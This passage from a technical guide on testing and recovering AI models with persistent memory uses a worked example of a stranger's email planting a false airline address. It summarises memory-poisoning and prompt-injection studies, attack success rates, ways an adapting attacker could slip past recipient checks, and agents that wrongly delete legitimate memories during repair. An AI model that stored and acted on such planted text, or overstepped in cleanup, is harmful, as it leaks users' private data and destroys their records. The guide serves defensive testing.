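2. Prepare three inboxes. One contains the stranger's notice, one contains a genuine notice from the airline, and one contains neither.
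3. Starting from the saved copy, ask for a summary of each inbox and continue for a few turns, in case the assistant delays its memory write. Then search every store for the address.
4. Hold harmless sessions. Repeat the whole run with those sessions in different orders.
5. Ask the assistant to write to the airline about a cancelled flight. Record what it recalls, drafts and sends, using a test mail server that keeps messages instead of delivering them.
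6. Return to the saved copy and ask for messages in which M2 belongs, such as one to the pharmacist, and messages in which it doesn't, such as the landlord letter.
7. Show the attacker how the defence works, let him improve the notice, and run the test again.

The saved copy matters because testing an assistant with memory changes it. A question about medication could leave a new memory that affects the next test. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), which evaluates two personal agents, avoids this by building each memory once from 18 sessions and starting every test from the same frozen state.

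At each stage, the developer asks one question about content coming in and one about data going out.

| Stage | M3 coming in | M2 going out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Is the false address in any store, in any wording? | Which stores hold M2 or a summary of it? |
| Recall | Did the address reach the text the model read? | Did M2 reach that text? |
| Activation | Did the assistant choose the address as the recipient? | Did the assistant put M2 in its draft? |
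| Exit | Did the test server receive an email for that address? | Did the message reach someone who may not have M2? |

*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) uses a similar trace for data leaking out. It follows a single memory's identifier from storage through retrieval to the prompt, then scores whether the answer discloses the fact. It judges disclosure by what appears in the output and doesn't take it as proof that the model used that memory, since the assistant might mention blood pressure because it guessed or because another memory hinted at it.

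To help determine the cause, the developer can remove the memory and repeat the request, or give the assistant the request with no history at all. The MemJoin benchmark in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* includes a no-history condition and two others that show where the protection comes from. One gives the model up to five memories selected by the search, and the other gives it everything in the store. If M2 leaks only when the model receives the whole store, the search kept it out of the other reply, and a differently worded request might retrieve it.

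### What the stages multiply to

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on agents that save their conversations. The attacker sends one message with two parts. The first covers a subject, such as health, so that the agent will retrieve the message when it is later asked about that subject. The second is a short string that the researchers tuned to make the model give an answer the attacker chose. The researchers filled the memory with conversations from 19 subject areas, planted one message for each target area, and then asked roughly 50 questions in that area. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

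When the search recalled the planted message, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time. Across all questions, the figure was 35.6%. The gap between them is the recall rate:

*P*(recalled and obeyed) = *P*(recalled) × *P*(obeyed, if recalled)

0.356 = 0.465 × 0.766

The reported recall rate is indeed 46.5%. On a second memory system, MemGPT, recall was 37.2% and success after recall was 48.6%, which again multiply to the reported overall rate, 18.1%. The stages don't have to be independent for this multiplication to hold, because the second rate counts only cases that passed the first.

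The 46.5% is the mean of three recall rates, each covering a different period. On average, the search recalled the message for 61.4% of first questions after the attack, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first 50. If the model still obeyed the recalled message 76.6% of the time, the attack would succeed on about 47% of first questions but only 27% of the first 50.

Testing with a single later question would also have hidden which attack lasts. In finance, an ordinary paragraph on the subject was recalled on the first question almost as often as the specially built text (51.6% against 52.4%). Over the first 50 questions, the rate for the ordinary paragraph fell to 5.6%, while the rate for the built text fell to 30.2%.

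Recording the stages can also reveal a risk when no attack succeeds. Tian and colleagues combined the same subject text with three older attack methods. None produced the attacker's answer, but the search still retrieved their messages for 27% to 35% of the first 50 questions. In an assistant with those results, hostile text would regularly reach the model, and only the model's response would prevent harm, so changing the model could remove that protection.

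These rates don't predict what would happen to a commercial assistant. The attacker needed the model's weights to tune the string, and the main target was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The same string failed completely on the 3B and 14B versions until the researchers tuned it on two models together.

The success rate among recalled memories can rise when a defence works. Suppose 100 false notices lead to 80 recalls and 40 misdirected emails. A screen then removes the clumsier notices, leaving 20 recalls and 16 misdirected emails. The success rate after recall has risen from 50% to 80%, but the attacker now gets 16 emails instead of 40 from the same 100 attempts. The developer should therefore report each stage both as a share of the stage before it and as a share of all attempts.

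### Harmless sessions in different orders

Step 4 needs several orders because the sequence of harmless conversations can decide the result, as it did in the Trojan Hippo tests. The uncertainty in an average over *n* random orders is roughly:

standard error = standard deviation / √*n*

With the searchable archive, Piet and colleagues found a standard deviation of 43 percentage points over 20 orders of the conversations. Since 43 / √20 is 9.6 points, even their average has a 95% margin of about 20 points either way. With 100 orders, the margin would be about 9 points. A result from one order is weak evidence about the next user, whose conversations will come in a different order.

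The subjects of the harmless sessions matter too. After planting each message, Tian and colleagues added only conversations on other subjects. The example user's harmless sessions should include some of her own travel conversations and real airline emails, because genuine records about the same subject can compete with M3 for a place in the context window. Leaving them out could exaggerate the danger, as in the MINJA tests on an empty memory.

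### What no successes in 20 trials means

Suppose the developer sends 20 false notices and none leads to an email. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, known as the one-sided 95% upper limit:

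upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials with no successes | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same limit applies to leaks without an attacker. If 20 landlord letters never mention the medication (M2), the leak rate could still be 14% per letter. At that rate, at least one of the next 40 letters would almost certainly mention it.

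Each Trojan Hippo rate is based on 20 test cases, so a reported zero has an upper limit of 14%, and one success (5%) has an upper limit of about 22%. Defences with rates of 0% and 5% differ by a single email, which is too little to choose between them.

Even the 14% upper limit may be too low, because the 20 cases are not fully independent. They share five emails, one for each sensitive subject. If an email that fails once tends to fail every time, the test is closer to five independent trials than 20. If all the cases sharing an email always had the same result, the upper limit would be 45%.

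A 0% success rate is also stronger evidence that a defence works when the attack often succeeded without it. With Gemini and the searchable archive, the success rate fell from 85% to 0% when the software blocked sends from tainted sessions, a drop far too large to be luck. With GPT-5-mini and the explicit list, the same defence cut the rate from 15% to 0%, or from three successes to none. If the defence had made no difference and the three successes had fallen at random among the 40 cases, all three would have landed in the undefended half about 12% of the time, so this drop is weak evidence that the defence did anything.

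For blocking sends, the developer also has the proof, which doesn't depend on the number of trials. But the proof covers only the design, and Jiang and colleagues found two successful attacks by running the released code. The developer therefore needs tests to check whether the software matches the design.

### Letting the attacker adapt

The upper limit accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a better attacker. Someone who wants the example user's data will change the notice when it fails, so testers have to change it too.

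The 80-character limit on memories in the Trojan Hippo tests shows how much it matters to test a defense against attacks adapted to it. In a small sample, successful attack emails averaged more than five times that length, so the limit would often have truncated an old email. The limit might have looked effective if Piet and colleagues had not searched for new emails with it in place.

The developer should measure each of the attacker's improved notices on fresh cases, as that study did. Otherwise a notice could succeed only because it mentions a particular person from the earlier cases.

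For the example assistant, an adapting attacker would look for ways around the recipient check. Since the software trusts addresses the user has typed, he might send a pre-filled link that puts the false address in her message box, or persuade her to copy it there. He might also spread the claim over several emails. The developer should record how many attempts the attacker had and what he knew, because a thousand attempts by someone who has read the defence's code are a much harder test than ten by someone who has never heard of it.

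Fully adapting the attack emails to a model can be expensive, so Piet and colleagues tested GPT-5 only with emails tuned for GPT-5-mini. The attack's zero success rate with extracted facts therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would resist emails tuned for GPT-5 itself.

### Memories that look harmless when saved

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how well defences cope when a memory's harm isn't visible at the write step. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases of three kinds:

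- A single record contains the whole false claim. M3 is of this kind.
- Several records are each plausible but mislead the assistant together. One email might mention that the airline has a second desk, another that this desk handles cancellations faster, and a third where to write to it.
- A dormant record does nothing until a particular request, such as the monthly accounts, brings it into play.

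Each case runs twice, once with the planted records and once without them, and the whole procedure is repeated five times. The corruption rate is the share of replies in the poisoned runs that match what the attacker wanted. The table gives averages over ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
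| Rank memories from less trusted sources lower | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Reject writes that conflict with trusted memories | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a language model judge each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combine source ranking, the conflict check and a filter for unusual entries | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The conflict check lets through more than four times as many split attacks as single-record attacks, and almost six times as many dormant ones, so a developer who tested it only on single records would wrongly conclude that it stops nearly everything. M3 might also get past the check more than 4.8% of the time, because the benchmark's single records typically overwrite something the assistant already knows, while the example user has no earlier rebooking address for M3 to contradict.

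To see where each attack stopped, Gao and colleagues logged whether the defence blocked the planted records, whether the search recalled them, and whether removing them changed the reply. Averaged over the defences that act at the write step, 47.2% of dormant attacks got through every stage and caused the harmful reply, compared with 25.8% of single-record attacks. For split attacks, the search was often a larger obstacle than the defence. In 38.6% of cases, the records entered memory but the search failed to return them all together. When it did return them all, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time. Better search could therefore make split attacks more successful.

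Removing the planted memories corrected between 88.9% and 95.7% of the corrupted replies, depending on the kind of attack, which supports the claim that those memories caused the harm.

*MemPoison* covers less of the chain than the protocol above. The model writes one short answer and has no tools, so the benchmark measures activation but not exit. The main tests put only background notes and planted records in memory, with no harmless sessions in between, and the search only counts shared words. The set of attacks is also fixed, so an attacker who studied the combined defence would probably succeed more often than the 10.7% average measured against it.

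### Counting wrong refusals

An assistant that saves nothing and sends nothing would pass every attack test. Gao and colleagues tested a similar defence, which rejects every new memory. It reduced the corruption rate to 3.7%, but the assistant got 2.2% of tasks right when the answer depended on a legitimate update.

Those extra tasks are necessary because an ordinary test without an attack can miss the loss of genuine updates. In the main tests, the three defences with the conflict check or the filter for unusual entries kept accuracy between 93.7% and 94.0% without an attack, barely below the 94.4% with no defence. But the background notes go straight to memory, and the runs without an attack contain no other writes, so the filters have nothing to reject. Those figures therefore cannot show how many genuine updates the filters would lose. The researchers also set the adjustable thresholds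 to keep about 85% of harmless memories in a separate sample, which means accepting the loss of roughly one in seven.

Step 2 of the protocol includes a genuine notice to test whether the assistant can distinguish it from the false one. If the assistant ignores the real rebooking desk as often as the false one, the defence has only made it ignore messages from airlines. The two notices should look alike and differ in the evidence a careful person would use, such as whether the airline's website gives the same address.

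For data going out, the developer counts two kinds of error:

leak rate = forbidden disclosures made / chances to make one

wrongful refusal rate = permitted disclosures withheld / chances to make one

Suppose the developer requests 100 messages in which M2 doesn't belong and 100 in which it does. One version of the assistant leaks M2 in eight of the first group and withholds it from five of the second. A stricter version leaks it in two but withholds it from 40, so the pharmacist or the real airline doesn't get the information in two messages out of five. An average of the two rates wouldn't show how often each version makes each mistake. GPT-4o showed the stricter version's pattern in *CIMemories*.

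If the software asks for confirmation, the developer should count those prompts separately from refusals, because approving one only delays the action. If the assistant asks about every email, though, she will soon start clicking without reading.

All the results have to come from one configuration. Otherwise, a developer could report the leak rate with strict labels and the usefulness with loose ones, though no user would get both results together. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with several users and one shared memory, measures usefulness, access control and forgetting together. The designs it tested had difficulty satisfying all three. Putting the long history into the prompt gave the best balance but needed a lot of computing. Designs that searched a separate memory still disclosed information to unauthorised users and allowed recovery of deleted facts.

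### Why published rates can't be ranked

It is tempting to put the published percentages in order and treat the highest as the worst threat. They measure different things.

| Study | Reported rate | What counts as success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 76.6% | The model gives the attacker's chosen answer | Questions for which the search recalled the planted message |
| Piet and colleagues | 85% with Gemini and the searchable archive | Private details reach the attacker by email | All test cases |
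| Gao and colleagues | 62.6% with no defence | The reply matches the attacker's target | All later requests in poisoned runs |
| Dash and colleagues | 64.5% for false facts in Hermes | The claim enters memory | All attempts |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 60–89% for goals involving tools | The assistant acts on the memory | Recalled memories |

The studies also assume different attackers. Tian's needs the model's weights, Piet's knows the system prompt and the memory design, and Gao's uses attacks prepared in advance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that the memory studies it reviews cannot be put in a single ranking because they differ in task design and in what they try to control.

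Memory settings can distort comparisons even within one test. *Memory Tax* (2026) points out that retrieving the same number of entries from two systems can expose very different amounts of text, because one may store short facts and the other whole conversations. It therefore compares systems by the share of stored tokens (the small units of text that models process) that reaches the model. Showing the model more of the store gives both M2 and M3 more chances to appear, so a developer comparing two designs should match this share or at least report it.

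The published rates also cover older models than current products use. The newest model attacked in *InjecMEM*, *MemPoison* and *Trojan Hippo* is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. Models from the later GPT-5.6 family appear in memory research, but in other roles. *Memory Tax* tests how useful memory is to GPT-5.6 Luna, and MemJoin uses GPT-5.6 Terra as one of its three judges. Neither shows whether those models would act on M3.

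The developer learns most by comparing two versions of the same assistant. Both can start from the same saved memory and go through the same sessions in the same orders, with the same held-out notices. The developer can then look at the cases in which one version sent M2 to the stranger and the other didn't. The attacker then needs another chance to adapt to the new version, because notices tuned to the old one would make the new one look safer than it is.

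## Detecting, deleting and recovering

Suppose an attack gets past the controls and reaches the example user:

- **1 March.** The assistant summarises her mail and stores the false rebooking address, M3.
- **15 March.** The airline cancels her flight. She asks the assistant to write to the airline, and the stranger receives M1 and M2.
- **18 March.** She asks the assistant to forget her medication, and it deletes M2.
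- **22 March.** She phones the airline, which has never heard of the address.

Three weeks after the assistant stored M3, the developer has to work out where it came from, what it affected and what data leaked out. The first steps are to stop the assistant from sending email and to copy every store and log. Deleting M3 straight away could destroy the only link to its source.

### The records an investigation needs

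| Question | Record that answers it | What it should show here |
|---|---|---|
| Where did M3 come from? | A log of memory writes, with the source of each entry | The assistant wrote M3 after reading the stranger's email |
| Which sessions recalled it? | A log of the memories placed in each context window | The session on 15 March, and perhaps others |
| Which memories came from it? | For each derived memory, what the model had in front of it at the time | A monthly summary and a saved procedure for rebooking |
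| What data left? | Sent mail, tool calls, search queries and web addresses opened | One email containing M1 and M2 |

A developer could easily leave out the recall log, because recalling a memory changes nothing in the store. Searching the sent mail for the false address would find the email of 15 March, but not a conversation in which the assistant showed the user the address and she wrote to it herself. Without a recall log, the developer has to treat every session since 1 March as possibly affected.

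### What Copilot's audit records show

Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs. According to Microsoft, security analysts can find these updates through a field called MemoryUpdated in its Defender and Sentinel monitoring tools, and combine them with other data to investigate incidents or build alerts. Microsoft says Copilot's ordinary audit logs list who started each interaction, when and where it happened, which files and emails Copilot accessed, and which agents and plug-ins took part.

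If the example assistant were Copilot, an analyst might find a memory update on 1 March and an interaction that morning in which Copilot read 30 emails. That would narrow the source to those 30 emails but wouldn't show which one was the stranger's. Even matching the two records by time takes some guesswork, because memory changes usually happen separately from the conversation.

The records Microsoft currently describes show that a memory changed, but not which later conversations recalled it or which summaries drew on it. Microsoft's stated goal is to trace source content to a memory, and then to trace that memory's influence on later interactions.

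An analyst may also need the earlier wording of a memory that Copilot has since merged or edited. In August 2026, Microsoft's roadmap listed keeping old versions for investigations as still in development (Microsoft, 2026).

Copilot keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, which is long enough for an attack discovered after three weeks. But if an attacker planted a dormant instruction in April and a question about tax triggered it the following January, the record of the instruction being saved to memory could be gone.

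Alerts could shorten the delay. An alert for every memory update that follows outside mail would have caught M3 on the first day, but it would also go off for every genuine flight confirmation. A narrower alert could go off when the assistant first emails an address that came only from outside mail. It would have gone off on 15 March, but it would have prevented the leak only if the software held the message until someone checked it.

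### Deleting M3 leaves copies

Deleting M3 from the user's memory page removes only that entry. The address may remain in the monthly summary, the search index, the transcript of the 1 March conversation, the rebooking procedure and any plan the assistant has cached for her next trip. The stranger's email is still in her inbox, so the assistant could save M3 again the next time it summarises her mail.

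*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists user profiles, records of past actions and an agent's notes on its own work among the places where information can remain. Some systems also save a model's internal calculations to avoid repeating them. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which reusing these saved calculations sometimes led to different decisions than processing the same visible text again, because the calculations carried information from their original context. A developer who inspects only the text could miss that influence.

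A delete function can create a new copy of the text it deletes. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) gave Mem0 six messages that contained three secrets, including a door code. Mem0 turned the messages into 11 memories. The researchers searched for the subjects they wanted it to forget and deleted the three matches. No live memory then contained a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, because its database kept the deleted data and its delete function writes the old text into a history table.

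*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would reveal information after the software had deleted the original record. The researchers gave an agent an invented code, let the software build a summary, and then deleted the record containing the code. When asked for the code once, Qwen2.5-7B gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar types of content. Matched agents that went through the same steps without receiving the code never produced it.

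The summary in that test joined the records word for word, so the code was bound to survive. A second experiment is more informative because it left no complete copy in memory, only the code's three parts and a rule for combining them. Three small models still rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

Recovery fell to zero when the software removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the surviving records. This worked because the benchmark had a complete list of each summary's sources. A filter that stopped the agent from writing the code back to memory did not remove the copies already there.

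For M3, the developer needs both measures, one to remove the existing copies and one to stop the stranger's email from creating another. The benchmark's filter blocks only exact matches, so a copy with different capitalisation would get past it. Blocking the email itself as a source of memories would be more reliable.

After cleaning up, the developer should search the assistant's raw replies as well as checking an automatic score. With one answer format, the scoring program in *AfterDeleteBench* recorded no recoveries for the model Phi-3, although 78 of the model's 104 replies contained the code.

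### Deleting M2 leaves clues

The user's own deletion on 18 March may also have failed. Even if no copy of M2 is left, other memories may mention a blood-pressure monitor she bought, a monthly trip to the pharmacy and her doctor's advice to eat less salt. Anyone who reads all three could guess that she takes medication.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured this with 456 secrets in 15 long fictional conversations. For each secret, at least one message states it outright and about eight others support it without stating it. No single clue is enough, but various combinations are. If *D* is the set of messages that state the secret and *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the smallest combinations of clues that reveal it, deleting a set of messages *X* works only if:

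*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The deletion has to include every direct statement and at least one clue from each combination. On average, deleting three well-chosen clues would have been enough to break all the combinations.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models. They asked about each secret in two ways, first through the assistant's own search and then by giving the same model every surviving record linked to the secret. After they deleted the direct statements, the surviving records still revealed 85% to 99% of the secrets. When they had a language model pick ten more messages to delete out of 20 candidates, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

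The assistant's answers made the deletion look more successful than it was. With an archive searched one message at a time and the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the assistant answered correctly for 7.5% of secrets after the extra deletions, while the surviving records revealed 41.4%. The share of recoverable secrets that the assistant's own answers missed was therefore:

(41.4 − 7.5) / 41.4 = 82%

If the example assistant replies that it doesn't know what medication the user takes, its search may simply have missed the clues.

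The main obstacle was finding the clues to delete. The search retrieved 20 candidate messages that resembled the deletion request, but these included only about half of a secret's clues. Similarly, a request to forget her medication might not find a note about salt. Widening the search to 60 candidates while still deleting ten lowered recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points in a sample of 144 secrets.

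Zhang and colleagues designed each secret to leave clues, and a real secret may leave fewer or none. Their percentages show how incomplete a deletion can be when clues exist, but they don't measure how often ordinary deletions fail.

### What the assistant learned from a bad memory

M3 may also have shaped procedures that don't contain the false address. For example, the assistant might have based a procedure for changing hotel bookings on its rebooking procedure. If the new procedure takes contact details from the latest notice in the inbox, searching for the false address would not find it.

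*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of inheritance in an agent that writes down reusable skills after each round of computer tasks and has access to its existing skills when it writes new ones. The agent's success rate on 50 tasks rose until the third round, then fell as its library grew from 105 skills to 179. The researchers tried to repair the library after the fifth round.

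| State of the skill library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Third round, the peak | 62.3% |
| Fifth round | 50.0% |
| Fifth round, without the eight harmful source skills | 51.7% |
| Fifth round, without those skills or anything derived from them | 56.7% |

Removing the source skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost, and also removing the skills derived from them recovered 6.7 in total. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two others. After the researchers removed the original, the agent still failed four of seven related tasks.

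The two repairs differed by the equivalent of only two or three tasks out of 50, so the exact figures are uncertain. Also, nobody had planted the harmful skills. Removing the descendants required records of which skills the agent had seen when it wrote each new one, and Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't keep such records. They conclude that agents should check skills before using them, because cleaning up later recovers too little.

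Planted skills can persist in a similar way. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that with some models but not others, hostile skills kept spreading after the researchers withdrew the attacker's original, because the agents had copied the harmful part into skills of their own. When this happens, the developer has to clean the whole skill library.

Cleaning too broadly does its own damage. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, poisoned agents' memories in 310 scenarios and then asked the agents to repair them, using the same request each time without naming the bad memory. They tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, among the cases in which the poisoning had succeeded:

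- the agent removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3%
- it kept every legitimate memory it was supposed to keep in 62.5%
- it did both in 56.1%

An agent that deleted M3 along with the user's real flight confirmation would pass the first test and fail the other two.

Repair rates depended heavily on the surrounding software. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw fully repaired 93.3% of cases, while Hermes fully repaired 24.0%. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, and a language model judged most of the results, agreeing with two human reviewers about 91% of the time. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer therefore can't assume that one product's repair rate applies to another product with the same model and memory system.

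### Making every derived copy unreadable

Ameur and colleagues propose a way to delete derived memories without having to find them. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. If *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are those earlier items and *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse, the key for a derived memory *d* is:

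key(*d*) = *H*(key(*p*₁), …, key(*p*ₘ), secret(*d*))

When the user asks the assistant to forget a message, the software destroys its ability to produce that message's key. After that, nobody can work out the key to any memory derived from the message, so those memories become unreadable too, even in old backups.

To test this, the researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a seven-billion-parameter model write the memories. They then deleted the secrets and simulated a thief who had every file and all the current keys. The thief recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with LinEra.

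The drawback is that LinEra also erases memories that had nothing to do with the secret, if the model happened to see the secret while writing them. A derived memory survives only if the user forgets none of the conversation turns behind it. If she forgets a random share *p* of all turns and a memory has *f* turns behind it, its chance of becoming unreadable is about:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

With *f* at 3.8 and *p* at 1%, that is just under 4%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also consulted earlier summaries, the average memory depended on about 181 turns, and most memories disappeared. The table compares this method with one in which the model extracts facts from four turns at a time. The answer score, out of 100, measures how closely the assistant's answers match the wording of the correct ones. It covers only questions that the assistant should still be able to answer.

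| How the model writes memories | Turns forgotten | Derived memories erased | Answer score before | Answer score after | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 1% | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Whole sessions | 10% | 99.6% | 27.8 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four-turn windows | 1% | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Four-turn windows | 10% | 32.7% | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Rebuilding means having the model write new memories from the surviving turns. This restored the scores in every case, and short windows left the software much less to redo. Short windows also gave better answers to begin with, though that may not hold for larger models, which could lose less detail when summarising a long session.

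An existing product might need changes to use this method. Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. When Ameur and colleagues added LinEra to Mem0 and used it to delete two of the six messages in a small test, only one of 11 memories remained.

In the example assistant, forgetting the stranger's email would make M3, the monthly summary and the rebooking procedure unreadable at once. It would also erase M1 if the model had seen the email when it last rewrote that entry, and the software would then have to rebuild M1 from what the user said. LinEra doesn't help if another message repeats the same information, so a second notice with the same false address would have to be dealt with separately.

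### Restoring a snapshot can undo a deletion

If the developer has no record of what came from M3, restoring a snapshot of the whole memory store from 28 February may be the only practical way to remove all of it. As Lin and colleagues point out, this kind of rollback doesn't require a history for each entry. But removing the hostile content this way would also erase three weeks of legitimate memories and bring back M2, which the user deleted on 18 March, breaking the promise to keep her data from being used again.

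The same conflict arises over permissions. If a colleague left the company on 10 March, restoring a snapshot from February could give him back his access to the office's shared memories.

The solution is to apply current deletions and permissions to every restored state before the assistant can use it. If *C*(*x*) means *x* and everything derived from it, the memories to restore are:

(snapshot ∪ legitimate later memories) − *C*(user's deletions) − *C*(hostile sources)

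For the example assistant, the developer would:

1. Restore the snapshot somewhere the assistant can't read it.
2. Remove M2 and everything derived from it, along with anything else the user has deleted since 28 February.
3. Replace the old permissions with the current ones.
4. Add back legitimate memories from March, leaving out anything derived from the stranger's email.
5. Search the result for M2 and M3, and test it, before reconnecting the assistant.

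The list of deletions has to be kept outside the snapshot, or restoring the store would also restore an older list without M2 on it. LinEra's keys have to be kept outside it too, because a backup that includes the old keys would make the forgotten memories readable again.

The list shouldn't repeat what the user wanted deleted. It can refer to M2 by an identification number or, like the filter in *AfterDeleteBench*, by a keyed fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the text with a secret key. With the fingerprint, the software can recognise the same text without storing a readable copy. But the fingerprint won't match a paraphrase, so the software still needs to know which memories came from M2.

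Investigation records create a similar problem. A full recall log would include the text of M2 each time the assistant had used it, and a history of old versions would preserve the entry she deleted. Someone who stole these records could learn about her medication even though the memory store no longer contained it. The developer can reduce this risk by recording ID numbers instead of text where possible, limiting who can open the remaining records, and setting a date for deleting them. The assistant should also be unable to search them.

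Identification numbers alone may not be enough to investigate an attack, because the developer needs to see the wording of M3. One compromise is to keep the full text of outside content longer than the text of what the user said. A court may still order the provider to keep both, as happened with ChatGPT's logs. In that case the provider should keep the preserved copy separate from the memory store, so that nobody restores it by mistake.

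### The email has already gone

A rollback can't recall the email of 15 March. The stranger has a copy of M2 on a system that neither the user nor the developer controls, and destroying the assistant's keys doesn't affect that copy. If the assistant had leaked a password, the user could change it, but she can't change her medical history.

The developer should tell her exactly what the assistant sent, when, and to which address. This is another reason to keep a record of outgoing data. She can then warn the real airline and be suspicious of any message that mentions her medication or seat preference, since the stranger now knows both. The developer should also check whether the assistant sent anything to the same address for other users, because the stranger may have sent them the same notice.

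## Judging whether a threat model covers both directions

A reviewer who has to approve a colleague's threat model, or decide whether a published one fits a product, can start quickly by looking for the sentences that deal with M2, the true and private memory, and M3, the false memory from a stranger. Seven checks make the search more thorough.

| Check | What a gap looks like in the document |
|---|---|
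| Every store and derived copy has a name | A diagram has one box marked "memory", with no summaries, search index, logs or backups |
| Every writer and reader has a name | "Users" are the only people mentioned, so strangers who send email and staff who read logs are missing |
| Harm without an attacker is included | Every threat begins with "an attacker", which leaves no place for the landlord letter |
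| Delayed effects are included | Every attack ends in the conversation where it began |
| Chains run from entry to exit | Injection and leakage have separate lists, and nothing connects them |
| A test could disprove the stated property | "Memories are handled securely" |
| There is a recovery plan | The document ends with prevention, or with a delete button |

A threat model can easily miss stores that nobody calls memory. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes such a case. It was published by OWASP, a non-profit known for its widely used lists of software risks, and written by a Cisco researcher who co-leads OWASP's entry on memory poisoning. In Cisco's demonstration against Claude Code, a malicious package changed both the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. The changes survived restarts,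 and a threat model that listed only the memory file would have missed the hooks. Anthropic's fix removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed the most trusted route.

Some gaps in a threat model are deliberate. The Trojan Hippo threat model, for example, leaves out accidental leaks because it belongs to a study of theft. A reviewer can accept a narrow scope if the authors state it and keep their conclusions within it. But a developer who copies such a model would be wrong to conclude from it that the assistant's memory is safe.

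### Applying the checks to OWASP and MITRE

OWASP covers the two directions in separate lists. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) includes an entry called Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry covers attackers who poison memory, document stores or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger hidden behaviour in later sessions. M3 fits this description well.

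The entry also covers some data going out. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* includes leaks between customers' vector stores under it and recommends separating memory by user. Both companies sell protection for AI agents, so their summaries also serve as advertising. Since the definition starts from an adversary, a developer who relied on this entry alone would have no reason to look for the landlord letter.

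OWASP's list for language-model applications has a separate entry for leaks, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*. The entry includes health records among the data at risk, and in one of its examples a user receives someone else's personal data without any attack, because the developer didn't clean the data properly. But much of its advice concerns training data, and it doesn't mention persistent memory. It connects the two directions by warning that an attacker can use prompt injection to get around disclosure rules in the system prompt, but it doesn't cover an instruction that an attacker planted weeks earlier.

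OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August, so a reviewer should check which edition a document cites. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure now rank first and second, according to SC Media, and the new edition has a category for hidden context exposure. The web-security company Invicti points out in its review of the edition that an injection saved to memory affects every later interaction that reads from the same store. Injection and disclosure still have separate entries, so a developer who works through them one at a time has to add the chain from M3 to M2.

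MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Technique AML.T0080, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers attackers who manipulate an agent's context to change its responses or actions. It distinguishes poisoning of memory from poisoning of a conversation thread, which helps a reviewer separate effects that last from effects that may end with the chat. It describes memory poisoning as adding "instructions or preferences". M3 fits the technique's broader definition but is neither an instruction nor a preference. A developer who took the description of memory poisoning literally might test only stored commands.

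One technique rarely describes a whole attack. Microsoft (2026) labelled the pre-filled links that planted promotional memories with both AML.T0080 and AML.T0051, the technique for prompt injection. A developer describing the theft of M2 through M3 would also need a technique for the email that carries the data out.

### Private computing and hostile content

Private-computing services run a model on servers designed so that even the company operating them can't read the user's data. Apple, for example, designed its Private Cloud Compute to keep no personal data after answering a request. This protects M2 from the operator and from anyone who later breaks into the server.

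It protects much less against M3. A server that keeps nothing can't store the false address, but the user's phone might store it and send it with each request. The model would then read M3 alongside M1 and M2, and the sealed server would process all three correctly. If the assistant then emailed the stranger, M2 would leak in an ordinary message that the user had asked for.

A reviewer should check whether the threat model covers hostile text inside the request. If it doesn't, a promise about who can read data on the server can still hold, but a developer who builds a memory feature on the service has to supply the defences against injection.

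### Microsoft's five principles

Microsoft's June 2026 article on memory security comes closer to a full threat model. Besides describing its product controls, Microsoft sets out five principles:

1. Establish the user's intent and the source of a memory before saving it.
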